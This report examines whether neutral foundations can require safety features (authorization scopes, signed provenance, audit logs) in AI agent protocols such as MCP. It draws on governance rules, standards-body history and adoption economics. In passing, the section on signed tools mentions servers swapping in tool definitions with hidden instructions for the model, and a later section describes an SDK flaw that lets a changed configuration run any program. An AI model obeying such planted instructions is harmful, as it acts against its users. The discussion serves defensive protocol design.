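# Can neutral foundations make safety features mandatory in AI infrastructure standards?

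## Open AI protocols, the foundations that run them, and three safety features

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, such as by searching a mailbox, querying a database or booking a room. An agent and the software it operates need an agreed message format. Since 2024, much of the industry has settled on open protocols, which are published message rules that anyone may implement. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created MCP, and a non-profit foundation now holds it. Anthropic's main competitors are paying members of the foundation.

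The people who write open AI protocols can require every product that uses them to limit what an agent can access, show where a tool came from and keep a record of what happened. They can also just recommend these safety features or leave them out.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear old drafts out of a company file store. MCP calls the AI application the host. The host contains a connector, called the client, which links it to the server, the program that offers the file store's functions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each client talks to exactly one server, so a host with six connections runs six clients.

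The client first sends the server a `tools/list` message to get a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments that the tool accepts. The host passes this information to the model along with the user's request. The model then picks a tool that deletes files and fills in three file names, a choice that no programmer wrote into the application.

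At this point the host can check permission for the first time by showing the user the three names and waiting for approval. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the current specification, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

If the user agrees, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. Until July 2026, a client on the web had to start with a handshake, and many servers then issued a session number that every later message had to repeat. Each request now stands alone and carries the protocol version and the client's details (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the server requires an access token, the request carries that too, and the server makes the second permission check by comparing what the token allows with what the call would do. The server can also return a question instead of a result ("Delete 3 files?" is the maintainers'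 example), and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. If the server has no question, it deletes the files and returns a result, which the client passes to the model.

The host should verify the server's origin earlier, when it first connects or receives the list of tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives it little to verify. A server supplies its own name, and the MCP chapter on tools warns that two servers may share one. A tool definition has fields for a title, a description and icons, but not for a signature. An encrypted web connection proves which domain the host has reached, but not who wrote the program running there or whether someone recently changed it.

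A record could be kept in three places. The host can record the user's request, the model's choice and the user's approval. The server can record the call and its effect but not the conversation, which MCP's designers deliberately keep from it. A company may also run a gateway between the host and the server, a checkpoint for network traffic that can read the tool's name from each request's header. A full account of the deletion would require joining at least two of these records, and the July 2026 version standardizes the names of the trace identifiers that make this possible.

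### What a neutral foundation owns

A neutral foundation is a non-profit that holds a project's assets so that no single company controls the project. These assets include the project's trademark, the repositories for its specification and code, and a bank account funded by membership fees. The trademark is important because its owner can decide which products may carry the project's name.

Paying for a foundation is formally separate from writing its protocols. Eight companies each paid $350,000 to become top-tier members of the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's new home, and The Stack reported that this gives them influence over strategy, budget and the approval of new projects. The board these members sit on does not edit the protocol. Model Context Protocol (2025) said at the handover that each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction, and the same maintainers continued to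 decide on changes through written proposals. The maintainers would therefore have to write any requirement that makes a safety feature mandatory. The foundation supplies the name, the money and the neutrality that persuades rivals to follow.

Companies give away successful protocols largely because competitors hesitate to build on something a rival can change at will. Google said it donated its A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation, the large non-profit that also houses the Linux operating system, to speed up adoption while keeping the technology independent of any vendor. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) makes the same case, arguing that the more than 150 organizations backing the protocol, direct competitors among them, will stay together only if no participant is in control.

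The founding statements describe adoption as the motive, which is plausible, although the statements come from interested parties. They mention safety mostly as an adjective. Bloomberg's statement was more specific, saying that its chief technology officer wanted to extend MCP so that regulated financial firms could use it securely and within their rules.

### From Anthropic to the Linux Foundation

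Anthropic built MCP for its own teams and published it as open source in November 2024. Within a year, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is a directed fund, which means it has its own board and budget inside the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) states that the aim was to keep MCP open, neutral and community-driven.

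At the time of the donation, MCP's software development kits, the ready-made libraries for building clients and servers, had 97 million downloads a month. By July 2026 the figure had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Downloads overstate use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a better measure, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, though it gives no absolute number.

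The Agentic AI Foundation has also grown, from 49 members named in its founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) to the 305 it counted by 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Four more projects joined that same day (Deutscher, 2026).

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and later donated, had arrived earlier, in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes MCP as the link between an AI application and its tools, and A2A as the link between independent agents. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to delegate work to that agent. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let an agent prove its identity.

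### Four older bodies

Agent protocols are young, and most of the evidence on mandatory features comes from organizations with longer histories.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has developed the internet's basic protocols since 1986, including the one that encrypts web traffic. People participate as individuals, and the IETF publishes its standards for free in a numbered series called RFCs. It also maintains OAuth, a framework that lets a user authorize one program to act on their account in another. MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth.

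Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 1994. Its members are organizations, including the companies that make the main browsers. It publishes standards for how web pages look and behave.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation dates from 2015, when Google gave it Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across large numbers of machines. Kubernetes is the closest precedent for MCP because one company handed its own project to a foundation, and that company's rivals then adopted it.

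The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), formed in 2020, works on the security of open source software, including ways to sign a program and document how it was built. OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation are both part of the Linux Foundation, and Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, listed them as sister foundations of MCP's new home. The IETF and the W3C are an older type of standards body that mainly produces texts, while the Linux Foundation's members mostly share code.

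### Three features, and the words that require them

An authorization scope is a named limit on what an access token permits, such as reading files but not writing them. If the assistant in the example had held a read-only token, a server that enforced the limit would have refused the deletion regardless of the model's output or what the user clicked.

Provenance is verifiable information about who made something, what they made it from and how. It is usually an attestation, a signed statement that others can check. For the file-store server, this might be a signature that ties the program to a known publisher and a particular version of the source code.

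An audit log is a record of who did what and when, kept so that others can check it later. Unlike the logs programmers keep for their own use, it has to be trustworthy even to someone who doubts the person keeping it.

Specifications use normative keywords, which the IETF defined in 1997, to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an option. MCP follows a later clarification that these words have their special meanings only when written in all capitals.

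The draft overview of Model Context Protocol's 2026 specification states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is in lower case, so by the document's own convention it is ordinary English and not a formal requirement. The chapter on tools uses a capitalized SHOULD for the same point. It also uses SHOULD for clients logging tool use for audit, and MUST for servers implementing "proper access controls", but it doesn't define "proper".

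### Four degrees of force

Standards that use the word MUST can still differ in what they make compulsory. Requiring products to support encryption is much weaker than requiring them to use it. Encryption of web connections illustrates how much these requirements can vary.

| Degree of force | What it means | Encryption of a web connection |
|---|---|---|
| Optional in the text | A product may include the feature or omit it | A browser or web server with no encryption at all still conforms |
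| Mandatory to implement | Every conforming product must contain the feature, though its user may leave it off | Every browser and server can encrypt, but a site's operator may still send pages in the clear |
| On by default | The feature works unless someone turns it off | A newly installed server encrypts from the start, and its operator has to change a setting to stop it |
| Mandatory to use | Communication without the feature does not conform, and the other side refuses it | The browser will not load an unencrypted page |

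Turning a safety feature on by default often makes more practical difference than requiring vendors to implement it, because many operators never change a setting that works. This may not depend on the specification, since a vendor can choose a safe default that no standard requires.

Encryption is easy to enforce in one respect, because a browser can tell whether a connection is encrypted and refuse one that isn't. Scopes are similar, because a server sees the token, and a host could in principle reject a tool without a valid signature. But neither side of an MCP call can see whether the other kept a log, so a rule that made audit logs mandatory to use would need further proof, such as a signed receipt or an outside inspection. In their overview, the maintainers acknowledge a broader limit on consent, privacy and tool safety, writing that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at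 the protocol level".

One view is that neutral foundations can move scopes, provenance and audit logs up this scale, because a foundation gathers the companies whose products make up most of the market, and a rule that all of them accept puts none at a disadvantage. For example, earlier versions of MCP recommended that a server prompt the user only while handling a request from that user's side. The maintainers made this a requirement in the July 2026 release to prevent unsolicited prompts.

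The rival answer is that foundations reliably drop such requirements to win adoption, because their members joined for that purpose. MCP's first design principle is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", and every added requirement makes them harder to build. New capabilities increasingly ship as extensions, which are optional, and each side declares the ones it supports. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, welcomed this because a simple implementation can stay simple. It also lets developers leave out any safety feature that ships as an extension.

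The July release gives the sceptics some support, because it made the headers that help operators route traffic compulsory but only recommended the audit log. There is also an innocent explanation, since a server can check a header on arrival but not a client's log. The protocol is only two years old, so its record is too short to settle the matter. The IETF, the W3C and Kubernetes have been setting requirements long enough for some to have lasted in the market and others to have failed.

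## Who decides what a protocol requires

A safety feature becomes mandatory in MCP only if a group of eight engineers, the core maintainers, agrees to put it in the specification. Most proposals must win over a working group before the core maintainers consider them. The companies that fund the Agentic AI Foundation have no formal vote at either stage.

### From draft to final status

Suppose an engineer at a bank wants every Model Context Protocol (MCP) server to sign its tool definitions so that clients can check who wrote them. The engineer has to write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document that states the exact rule and the reasons for it. MCP's *SEP Guidelines* require one for any change to the protocol's messages, any change that breaks existing software, and anything controversial.

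The engineer can publish a draft straight away, but it has no official status until one of MCP's working groups, each covering an area such as transport, sponsors it. If no group does so within 180 days, the project closes the draft and labels it dormant. Unlike a rejected proposal, which comes back with recorded feedback, a dormant one may simply have failed to interest anyone. The core maintainers can also sponsor a proposal, but according to the guidelines, they generally won't unless it is their own.

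Sponsorship depends on consensus within the group, and newcomers aren't full members. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Group Governance and Charter Template* requires prospective members to participate steadily for three months and be nominated by an existing member or lead. Any lead or core maintainer can object within seven days. The engineer also needs a working prototype that reviewers can run. This sensibly tests whether an idea is practical, but it favors people whose employers give them time to build one.

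When the proposal is ready, a representative of the sponsoring group puts it on the agenda of the core maintainers, who meet every two weeks. They accept it, reject it or return it with comments. Their criteria are a working prototype, a clear benefit to the MCP ecosystem, community support, and fit with the roadmap and design principles. Because the first design principle favors servers that are easy to build, a proposal that would require every server to manage signing keys starts at a disadvantage. Security isn't a separate criterion, although authors must describe their proposal's security implications or state that there are none.

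After a proposal is accepted, its author writes the specification text and finishes a reference implementation. If the change affects behavior that the other side of the connection can observe, the proposal also needs a passing conformance test. The sponsor then marks it final. A rule requiring clients to keep an audit log would probably not need the test, because the log never appears in the messages. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, and the review window closes two and a half months earlier (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

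### The maintainers and the paying members

Model Context Protocol has eight core maintainers. Two of them, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, are lead maintainers. Either can veto any decision by the others, and the leads also appoint and remove core maintainers. The other six are Peter Alexander, Caitie McCaffrey, Kurtis Van Gent, Clare Liguori, Paul Carleton and Nick Cooper. Under the protocol's governance document, individuals hold seats with no term limit. The document doesn't reserve seats for any company or limit how many maintainers may work for the same employer.

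*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) lists Soria Parra and Carleton at Anthropic and Cooper at OpenAI. McCaffrey works at Microsoft, according to the author's note in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). At least half of the group therefore comes from companies with guaranteed seats on the foundation's board, and an Anthropic employee still holds a personal veto over the protocol that Anthropic gave away.

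The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in tiers. All eight Platinum memberships are taken, and each comes with a seat on the Governing Board. Gold members pay $200,000 a year and elect one person to a seat they share. They elected Zhong Wu of Shopify in January 2026. Silver membership starts at $5,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies join free but get no vote or board seat. All these benefits are subject to the foundation's charter.

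Besides its say over strategy, budget and new projects, the board recruits members, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The foundation also has a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member. The committee sets the entry requirements for new projects and reviews applications, but it doesn't edit protocols.

| Decision | Who takes it | Seats that come with membership fees |
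|---|---|---|
| Changing MCP's text | The core maintainers, subject to a lead maintainer's veto | None |
| Changing MCP's governance rules | Lead maintainers propose, two-thirds of core maintainers approve, and LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company, must agree | None |
| Admitting a new project | More than half of all Technical Committee members, then the Governing Board | All eight committee seats, and the board seats below |
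| Setting the budget | The Governing Board | Eight Platinum seats and an elected Gold seat |

The Linux Foundation's *Project governance* describes the separation of money from technical decisions as deliberate. Because of this separation, the foundation has the most influence over safety before it admits a project. The Technical Committee could, for instance, refuse protocols that have no audit log. After admission, the foundation has no comparable power over a protocol's text.

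The foundation also runs its own working groups, separate from MCP's. Two of the first seven cover "security and privacy" and "observability and traceability", and members such as Cisco and Shopify supply the chairs, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*. These groups send proposals to the board and the Technical Committee. If one of them wanted mandatory audit logs in MCP, it would still need an MCP working group or the core maintainers to sponsor a SEP.

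### Why enterprise features become extensions

In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers published a roadmap with four priorities. One was enterprise readiness, which covered audit trails, single sign-on (one company login for many services), gateway behavior, and moving configurations between products. The maintainers called it the least defined of the four. No working group existed for it, so they asked companies with these problems to help form one.

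They also expected most of this work to become extensions, because enterprise needs "shouldn't make the base protocol heavier for everyone else". This is reasonable, since a hobbyist's weather server has little use for an audit trail, and its author might choose another protocol or ignore the rule if MCP required one. But a server that can delete a company's files uses the same base protocol, and its developer can skip the extension just as easily.

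SEP-2133 set up the extension framework, and the July release added it to the specification. An extension goes through the same review as a change to the core. A first accepted proposal gives it beta status, and a second makes it stable. An extension can contain any number of MUSTs, but they bind only products that declare support for it.

Extensions can move into the core later. The maintainers intend this for Tasks, which handles long-running jobs. They turned it from an experimental core feature into an extension in July. An extension could also spread through official software development kits (SDKs) without becoming part of the core. Under the November 2026 roadmap, a working group is supposed to decide what SDKs "must support natively". If those requirements ever included audit records, many developers would get them without asking for them.

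So far, single sign-on has advanced further than audit trails. McCaffrey described how organizations can now use their own login systems to control which Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers their employees can access. MCP's November roadmap lists agent identity and enterprise security as a priority but includes no deliverable for audit trails.

### How long a requirement lasts

Rules in the core are fairly hard to remove quickly. MCP's maintainers used to handle removals case by case. For example, in March 2025 they added batching, which let a client send several requests together, and removed it three months later without a deprecation period. Large implementers complained of the opposite problem, telling a maintainer meeting in New York that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

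SEP-2596, the lifecycle policy of the Model Context Protocol, is a compromise between the two. To retire a feature, someone must write a SEP that gives the reason and explains what users should do instead. The feature then stays in the specification for at least twelve months from the release that first marks it as deprecated. After that, the core maintainers may remove it but don't have to. They can shorten the wait to ninety days if the feature has a security flaw that can't be fixed in place and either attackers are exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory about it.

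The policy covers behavioral requirements as well as messages, so the maintainers can't drop a safety rule from one release to the next. However, it doesn't cover weakening a MUST to a SHOULD, which would have much the same effect. It also applies only to the core, and extensions follow a separate lifecycle.

MCP's rules allow a feature to be deprecated if its adoption is negligible relative to the work of maintaining it. This could work against optional safety features, since few developers may adopt them and that low adoption would then be grounds for removal. The project has no shared usage data and relies on what SDK maintainers report. MCP's logging feature has already been deprecated.

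### An outside proposal for signed tools

The bank engineer's idea resembles a real proposal. In March 2026, Sharif proposed a layer of digital signatures for MCP on behalf of a company called CyberSecAI (*MCPS*, 2026).

MCPS wraps each message in a signed envelope. The sender converts the message to a standard form, so both sides compute the same bytes, and signs it. A timestamp and a single-use number stop an attacker from resending an old message. A credential called an agent passport ties the signing key to a web address. Tool authors also sign each tool's name, description and input format. The client stores a fingerprint of this definition so it can detect if a server later swaps in a different one, such as one with hidden instructions for the model.

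The draft defines trust levels from 0 to 4 and requires tool signatures from level 3 up. A server can reject clients below the level it chooses. But the first design goal is that software without MCPS must keep working unmodified, so the proposal wouldn't have made signatures mandatory across MCP even if everyone had endorsed it. Sharif also acknowledges that a signature proves who wrote a tool, not that the tool is safe, since a malicious operator can sign a malicious tool.

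In *We submitted MCPS to the IETF*, posted by razashariff, Sharif pitched MCPS to developers with the line "MCP is HTTP. We're building HTTPS." Both the post and the draft cite a scan of 518 MCP servers in which 41% had no authentication. That figure needs some caution because the post calls the scan "our audit", while the draft credits it to TapAuth.

Anyone can upload an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless the author renews it, so "submitted to the IETF" can also suggest more IETF involvement than there was. By May 2026, the IETF had neither approved nor rejected Sharif's MCPS draft, and its record gives no reasons. No working group had adopted the draft, no member of the IETF's leadership had taken responsibility for it, and its history listed only the steps of the upload. In August, Sharif issued a second version, which expires in February 2027.

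MCP's maintainers haven't adopted MCPS either. The Model Context Protocol index for November 2026, which lists accepted and final proposals, doesn't include it. The roadmaps suggest a plausible but undocumented explanation. In March, deeper security work was outside the four main priorities, and the maintainers promised to review it only as time permitted. By November they had made agent identity a priority, but they planned to improve security "by adopting existing standards". They chose DPoP, an IETF standard that requires a client to prove it holds the key tied to its access token, so a stolen token is much less useful.

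DPoP overlaps with the message signing in MCPS, as Sharif acknowledges in the draft. But DPoP doesn't cover tool definitions, and the November roadmap has no deliverable for signing them. The bank engineer would therefore face a longer wait and a stricter standard than someone working on agent identity.

OpenSSF is another natural place for such a design because of its work on software signing. It could develop MCPS or recommend it to developers, but it couldn't make it part of MCP.

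### Who can block a weak specification elsewhere

The older bodies give more people the power to stop a weak text, including some who didn't help write it.

IETF working groups decide by rough consensus, which their chairs judge without counting votes. The group must address every serious objection but need not satisfy everyone who raised one, so a single engineer with a good technical argument can hold up a popular draft until the group answers that argument. The finished draft goes out for comment across the whole IETF and then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, whose members include directors for security. Any member can block publication by filing a "discuss" position, which the authors normally have to resolve, although the steering group has a rarely used way to override a holdout.

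Every RFC must also contain a section on security considerations. In RFC 3552 (2003), Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver set out what belongs there. Authors should assume that an attacker controls the network, explain which attacks the protocol resists, and admit which ones it doesn't. The attacks they have to cover include eavesdropping and replayed, forged or altered messages. Authors must disclose a weakness but don't necessarily have to repair it. But disclosure gives the security directors something specific to object to, and they can hold a draft until its authors add the missing protection.

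A W3C specification needs wide review before it can reach the later stages. This includes horizontal review, in which specialist groups check every specification for accessibility, internationalization, privacy, security and fit with the web's architecture. People who still disagree can file a formal objection, which now goes to a council that includes the W3C's elected Advisory Board. Objections must be heard but can be overruled. In 2022, when the W3C's director still ruled on them, the W3C approved a standard for decentralized identifiers over the objections of Google, Apple and Mozilla.

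Kubernetes has the process closest to MCP's. A Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal needs a special interest group's support, much as a SEP needs a working group's, and its template includes a question about who will review security. A separate team must also approve the feature's production readiness, including how operators will monitor it and turn it off if it fails. Reviewers can hold a feature at an early stage until the answers are good enough.

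MCP's written process has no independent reviewer of this sort. Carleton and Delimarsky are responsible for security on the roadmap, and Delimarsky, as a lead maintainer, could veto a weak proposal. But both also belong to the group that sets release priorities. A security director at the IETF has more distance from the authors and can make approval conditional on a stronger requirement. The lack of independent review is a weakness in MCP's process, although the additional checks at other standards bodies also slow them down.

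### The influence of paying vendors

Critics of industry foundations argue that the vendors who fund them end up controlling them. In MCP's case, salaries matter more than membership fees, which buy no vote on the text. Companies pay the engineers who attend meetings for months and build prototypes, and those engineers go on to become maintainers. The IETF has a similar problem, because many of its participants work for vendors even though they formally speak for themselves. The Linux Foundation acknowledged the companies' motive, telling The Stack that they "want to make a market here".

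The usual reply is that nothing ships unless implementers agree, and MCP's history supports this. Its first official extension, MCP Apps, lets tools display interactive forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from OpenAI's existing kit and a community project, and Nalley reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Visual Studio Code and Block's agent goose all shipped it. By contrast, most implementers haven't adopted the specification's long-standing annotations, which mark who content is for and how important it is. The maintainers are now considering whether to deprecate them.

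This is a good argument for giving vendors a large say, but not for letting them decide alone. Interactive charts made every participating company's product more attractive. A mandatory audit log would take up the same companies' engineering time and could expose their mistakes, while much of the benefit would go to customers, regulators and people harmed by an agent's actions. Those groups can join MCP's discussions, but its process doesn't require their consent.

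## Why adoption pressure works against mandatory safety features

A protocol is worth more to each participant when more people use it. Economists call this a network effect, and it gives the people who run a young protocol a strong reason to remove anything that might keep developers away. A compulsory safety feature can deter developers by adding to their work. Even engineers who take security seriously have this incentive.

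### Platforms compete for developers

The classic account is Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), written when Microsoft Windows dominated personal computing. Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, noted that software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, becomes more valuable as more people use it, and is expensive to switch away from. Markets for such products tend to end up with one dominant firm, so releasing a product early is worth more than releasing a secure one. It was therefore rational for vendors to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

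Platform owners also try harder to attract application developers than to attract users, because users go where the applications are. Anderson concluded that "mandatory security would subtract value" from a platform by making developers' work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, so the controls often made no difference. An MCP server that requests a token with every permission defeats authorization scopes in much the same way.

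When security is missing, the losses often fall on someone other than the person who could have provided it. Anderson compared banks in different countries. When American customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

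Anderson's argument applies less directly to MCP than to Windows, because nobody sells MCP. But the companies that employ its maintainers sell AI assistants, and each new MCP server makes those assistants more useful.

### Choosing a lenient standards body

A company that wants outside approval for its technology can often choose who gives it. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes this choice as a game between the technology's owner, a standards body and prospective users. Some bodies care mostly about users, while others give more weight to the owner's profit.

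Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a compact version. The users' benefit is *a* + *b* + *c*. Here *a* is the known strength of the proposal, *b* is its hidden quality, and *c* is the value of any concessions to users, such as free patent licenses. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit. The game then runs as follows:

1. The sponsor chooses a standards body and a level of concessions.
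2. The body examines the technology, learns *b*, and decides whether to endorse it.
3. The users, who can't observe *b*, adopt the technology if the endorsement leads them to expect a benefit.

A body that cares about the sponsor's profit will endorse some technologies that users would be better off without, so users trust its endorsement less. A tougher body endorses fewer technologies, but its endorsement is more persuasive. The sponsor therefore does best with the most lenient body that users still believe. A sponsor with a strong proposal can choose a friendlier body and concede less, while one with a weak proposal needs a tougher body and must concede more. But Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) found in *Certifying New Technologies* that a body can't certify effectively unless it gives users' interests enough weight.

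Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 standards bodies. Bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and the relationship was stronger in fields with many bodies to choose from. In their theory, the relationship can reverse when there are few bodies, because a friendly one may need strict terms to make weak proposals acceptable to users. These findings are only indirect evidence about safety, because the concessions they measured were mainly patent licensing terms.

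Offering a safety feature helps win adoption only if users value it. A bank that won't adopt a protocol without audit logs has some bargaining power, but a customer who never asks about logs has none.

MCP was a strong proposal by this standard, since rival assistants supported it before Anthropic gave it away. Under the model, Anthropic could therefore choose a sponsor-friendly foundation for it, and the foundation it co-founded has some sponsor-friendly rules. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) found in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the foundation's charter for the first three years. They found no similar veto period at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. This fits the model, but it isn't evidence that the founders wanted weak safety rules, and the veto doesn't cover MCP's text.

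Companies can also turn to another standards body when the first refuses them. This happened with TLS 1.3, the IETF's encryption protocol, when the European body ETSI published a variant without a protection that the IETF had insisted on.

### Security at first success and at large scale

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) examines why some internet protocols spread and others don't. The paper, RFC 5218, came from the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical body. It distinguishes ordinary success, in which a protocol meets its original goals and is widely deployed, from "wild" success, in which a protocol far outgrows its intended purpose or scale.

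To succeed initially, a protocol mainly has to meet a real need and benefit early adopters before everyone else has joined. Open code and an open specification also help. Security is a factor only in wild success, because attackers have little interest in a protocol that few people use. The early web spread even though it had no protection for credit card numbers and sent passwords as readable text.

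Thaler and Aboba found that even a wildly successful protocol can survive security flaws if its design allows them to be fixed later. WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption, was badly designed and couldn't be extended, but the wider Wi-Fi standard allowed it to be replaced. Some early online games didn't allow for such fixes and failed because their players could cheat.

RFC 5218 bases these conclusions on eight case studies and its authors' judgment. It measures success by deployment, so a protocol can count as successful while its users suffer from its flaws. Within those limits, it makes a reasonable case for launching a simple protocol and improving its security later.

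Later improvements to a standard have to work with everything people have already built. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from MCP's authorization rules. MCP originally relied on dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar client register itself with a server. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement it safely. In November 2025 the maintainers moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

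Compatibility was also at stake in April 2026, when the security company OX Security reported a flaw in how MCP's official software development kits start servers on a user's machine. The kits pass a command from the client's configuration to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can change the configuration can run any program. One proposed fix would have allowed clients to start only verified servers, which would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published the necessary file. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the configuration is trustworthy and that the host's developer is responsible for safeguards.

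Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit exist in MCP, and that each additional server makes repairs harder. They don't claim to have measured such a deficit.

### An illustration with 1,000 server makers

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives interact. Suppose 1,000 companies are deciding whether to build servers for a protocol. Joining is worth 3 + 6*s* to each company, where *s* is the share of companies that join. A safety feature is worth 1 to the company that adds it, and its cost is spread evenly across companies from 0 to 12.

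If the safety feature is optional, all 1,000 companies join, because joining is always worth at least 3. Once they have all joined, joining is worth 9 to each. A company adds the feature only if it costs less than 1, which is true for about 83 of them, or one in twelve.

Now suppose the feature is mandatory. Joining with the feature is worth 4 + 6*s* before costs, where *s* is the share of companies that join, so a company joins only if its cost is below that amount. Because costs are spread evenly up to 12, *s* = (4 + 6*s*)/12, which gives *s* = 2/3. If no company has joined yet, the 333 companies with costs below 4 join first. That raises the value of joining to 6, which brings the total to 500, and the total eventually settles at about 667.

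Shared software libraries could halve each company's cost, to between 0 and 6. Once two-thirds of the companies have joined, joining is worth 8, which is more than the highest cost any company faces. All 1,000 companies therefore join, even though the feature is mandatory.

| Rule and cost | Companies that join | Servers with the feature | Total gain to companies, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, full cost | 1,000 | 83 | 9,042 |
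| Mandatory, full cost | 667 | 667 | 2,667 |
| Optional, half cost | 1,000 | 167 | 9,083 |
| Mandatory, half cost | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

When companies pay the full cost of adding the feature, the mandate puts it on eight times as many servers but drives away a third of the companies. The mandate also hurts companies that like the feature. A company that could add it for free gains 10 when it is optional but only 8 when it is mandatory, because fewer other companies participate. Even with shared libraries, companies do better on average without the mandate, so a committee of their employees might still vote against it.

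Ozment and Schechter (2006) used a more general model of this kind in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. They concluded that anyone who imposes a mandate must either compensate those who lose from it or expect them to resist. Free libraries are one form of compensation.

Adoption of OAuth, an optional protection in MCP, is also fairly low. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 30% used OAuth and 41% had no authentication. In a different sample, *Exposed by Design* (2026) reported that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth.

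### Rivals, false compliance and outsiders

The example has no rival protocol, but suppose there were an empty one, equally useful and without a mandate, and each company could use only one of the two. At full cost, 417 companies would do better in the empty rival than under the mandate, even if everyone else stayed. Their move would make the rival more attractive and the original less so. Only 167 companies would remain in the original after the next round, and then they would leave too. At half cost nobody would leave, because every company gains at least 4 by staying and only 3 by moving to an empty rival.

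An established protocol can therefore mandate a safety feature much more easily if the feature takes little work to implement. MCP may be able to require more than the example suggests, since Bucknall and colleagues think that competing with it directly is probably infeasible. Many companies that might back a rival already support MCP through its foundation.

The example also assumes that companies tell the truth. If a company could falsely claim to have the feature at no cost, and nobody checked, all 1,000 would join, only 83 would really have it, and the mandate would achieve nothing. Mistakes can have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one security flaw in every one. They could fully test only those 119, so the result may not hold for the rest.

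Testing helps only if the tester has a reason to be strict. Anderson described how vendors under the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme, paid for their own evaluations and could look for the most lenient evaluator.

The most important omission is harm to people who never chose the protocol, such as someone whose records an agent leaks. Companies have no reason to include this harm in their calculations. If each server without the feature causes such harm and companies that leave cause none, the full-cost mandate is worthwhile for companies and outsiders combined when the average harm exceeds about 7 per unprotected server. With shared libraries, the threshold is 2.5.

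This also limits what the forum-shopping model can show about regulation. In the working paper *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole concluded that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive. But their basic model includes only the sponsor, the standards body and the users.

### What to look for in older standards

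The older bodies' records should show whether the party that implemented a safety feature also benefited from it. Thaler and Aboba found that protocols succeed most easily when those who implement them also benefit. SSH, a secure way to log in to remote computers, spread quickly partly because an organization could install it on its own machines and get the full benefit almost at once. Host developers have less reason to add the human approval step that MCP recommended for sampling, in which a server uses the host's model, because they do the work and the user gets most of the protection.

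A requirement is also more likely to last if companies that dislike it can't switch to a laxer standards body or protocol. Such an alternative matters most when compliance is expensive, as the example with the empty rival shows.

If a safety feature can be added later without breaking existing products, leaving it out of a standard's first version may do little lasting damage. But making it optional and hoping it spreads is risky. In *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, an IETF draft, Trammell (2018) observed that optional security protocols have been hard to deploy, partly because their benefits depend on many parties acting together.

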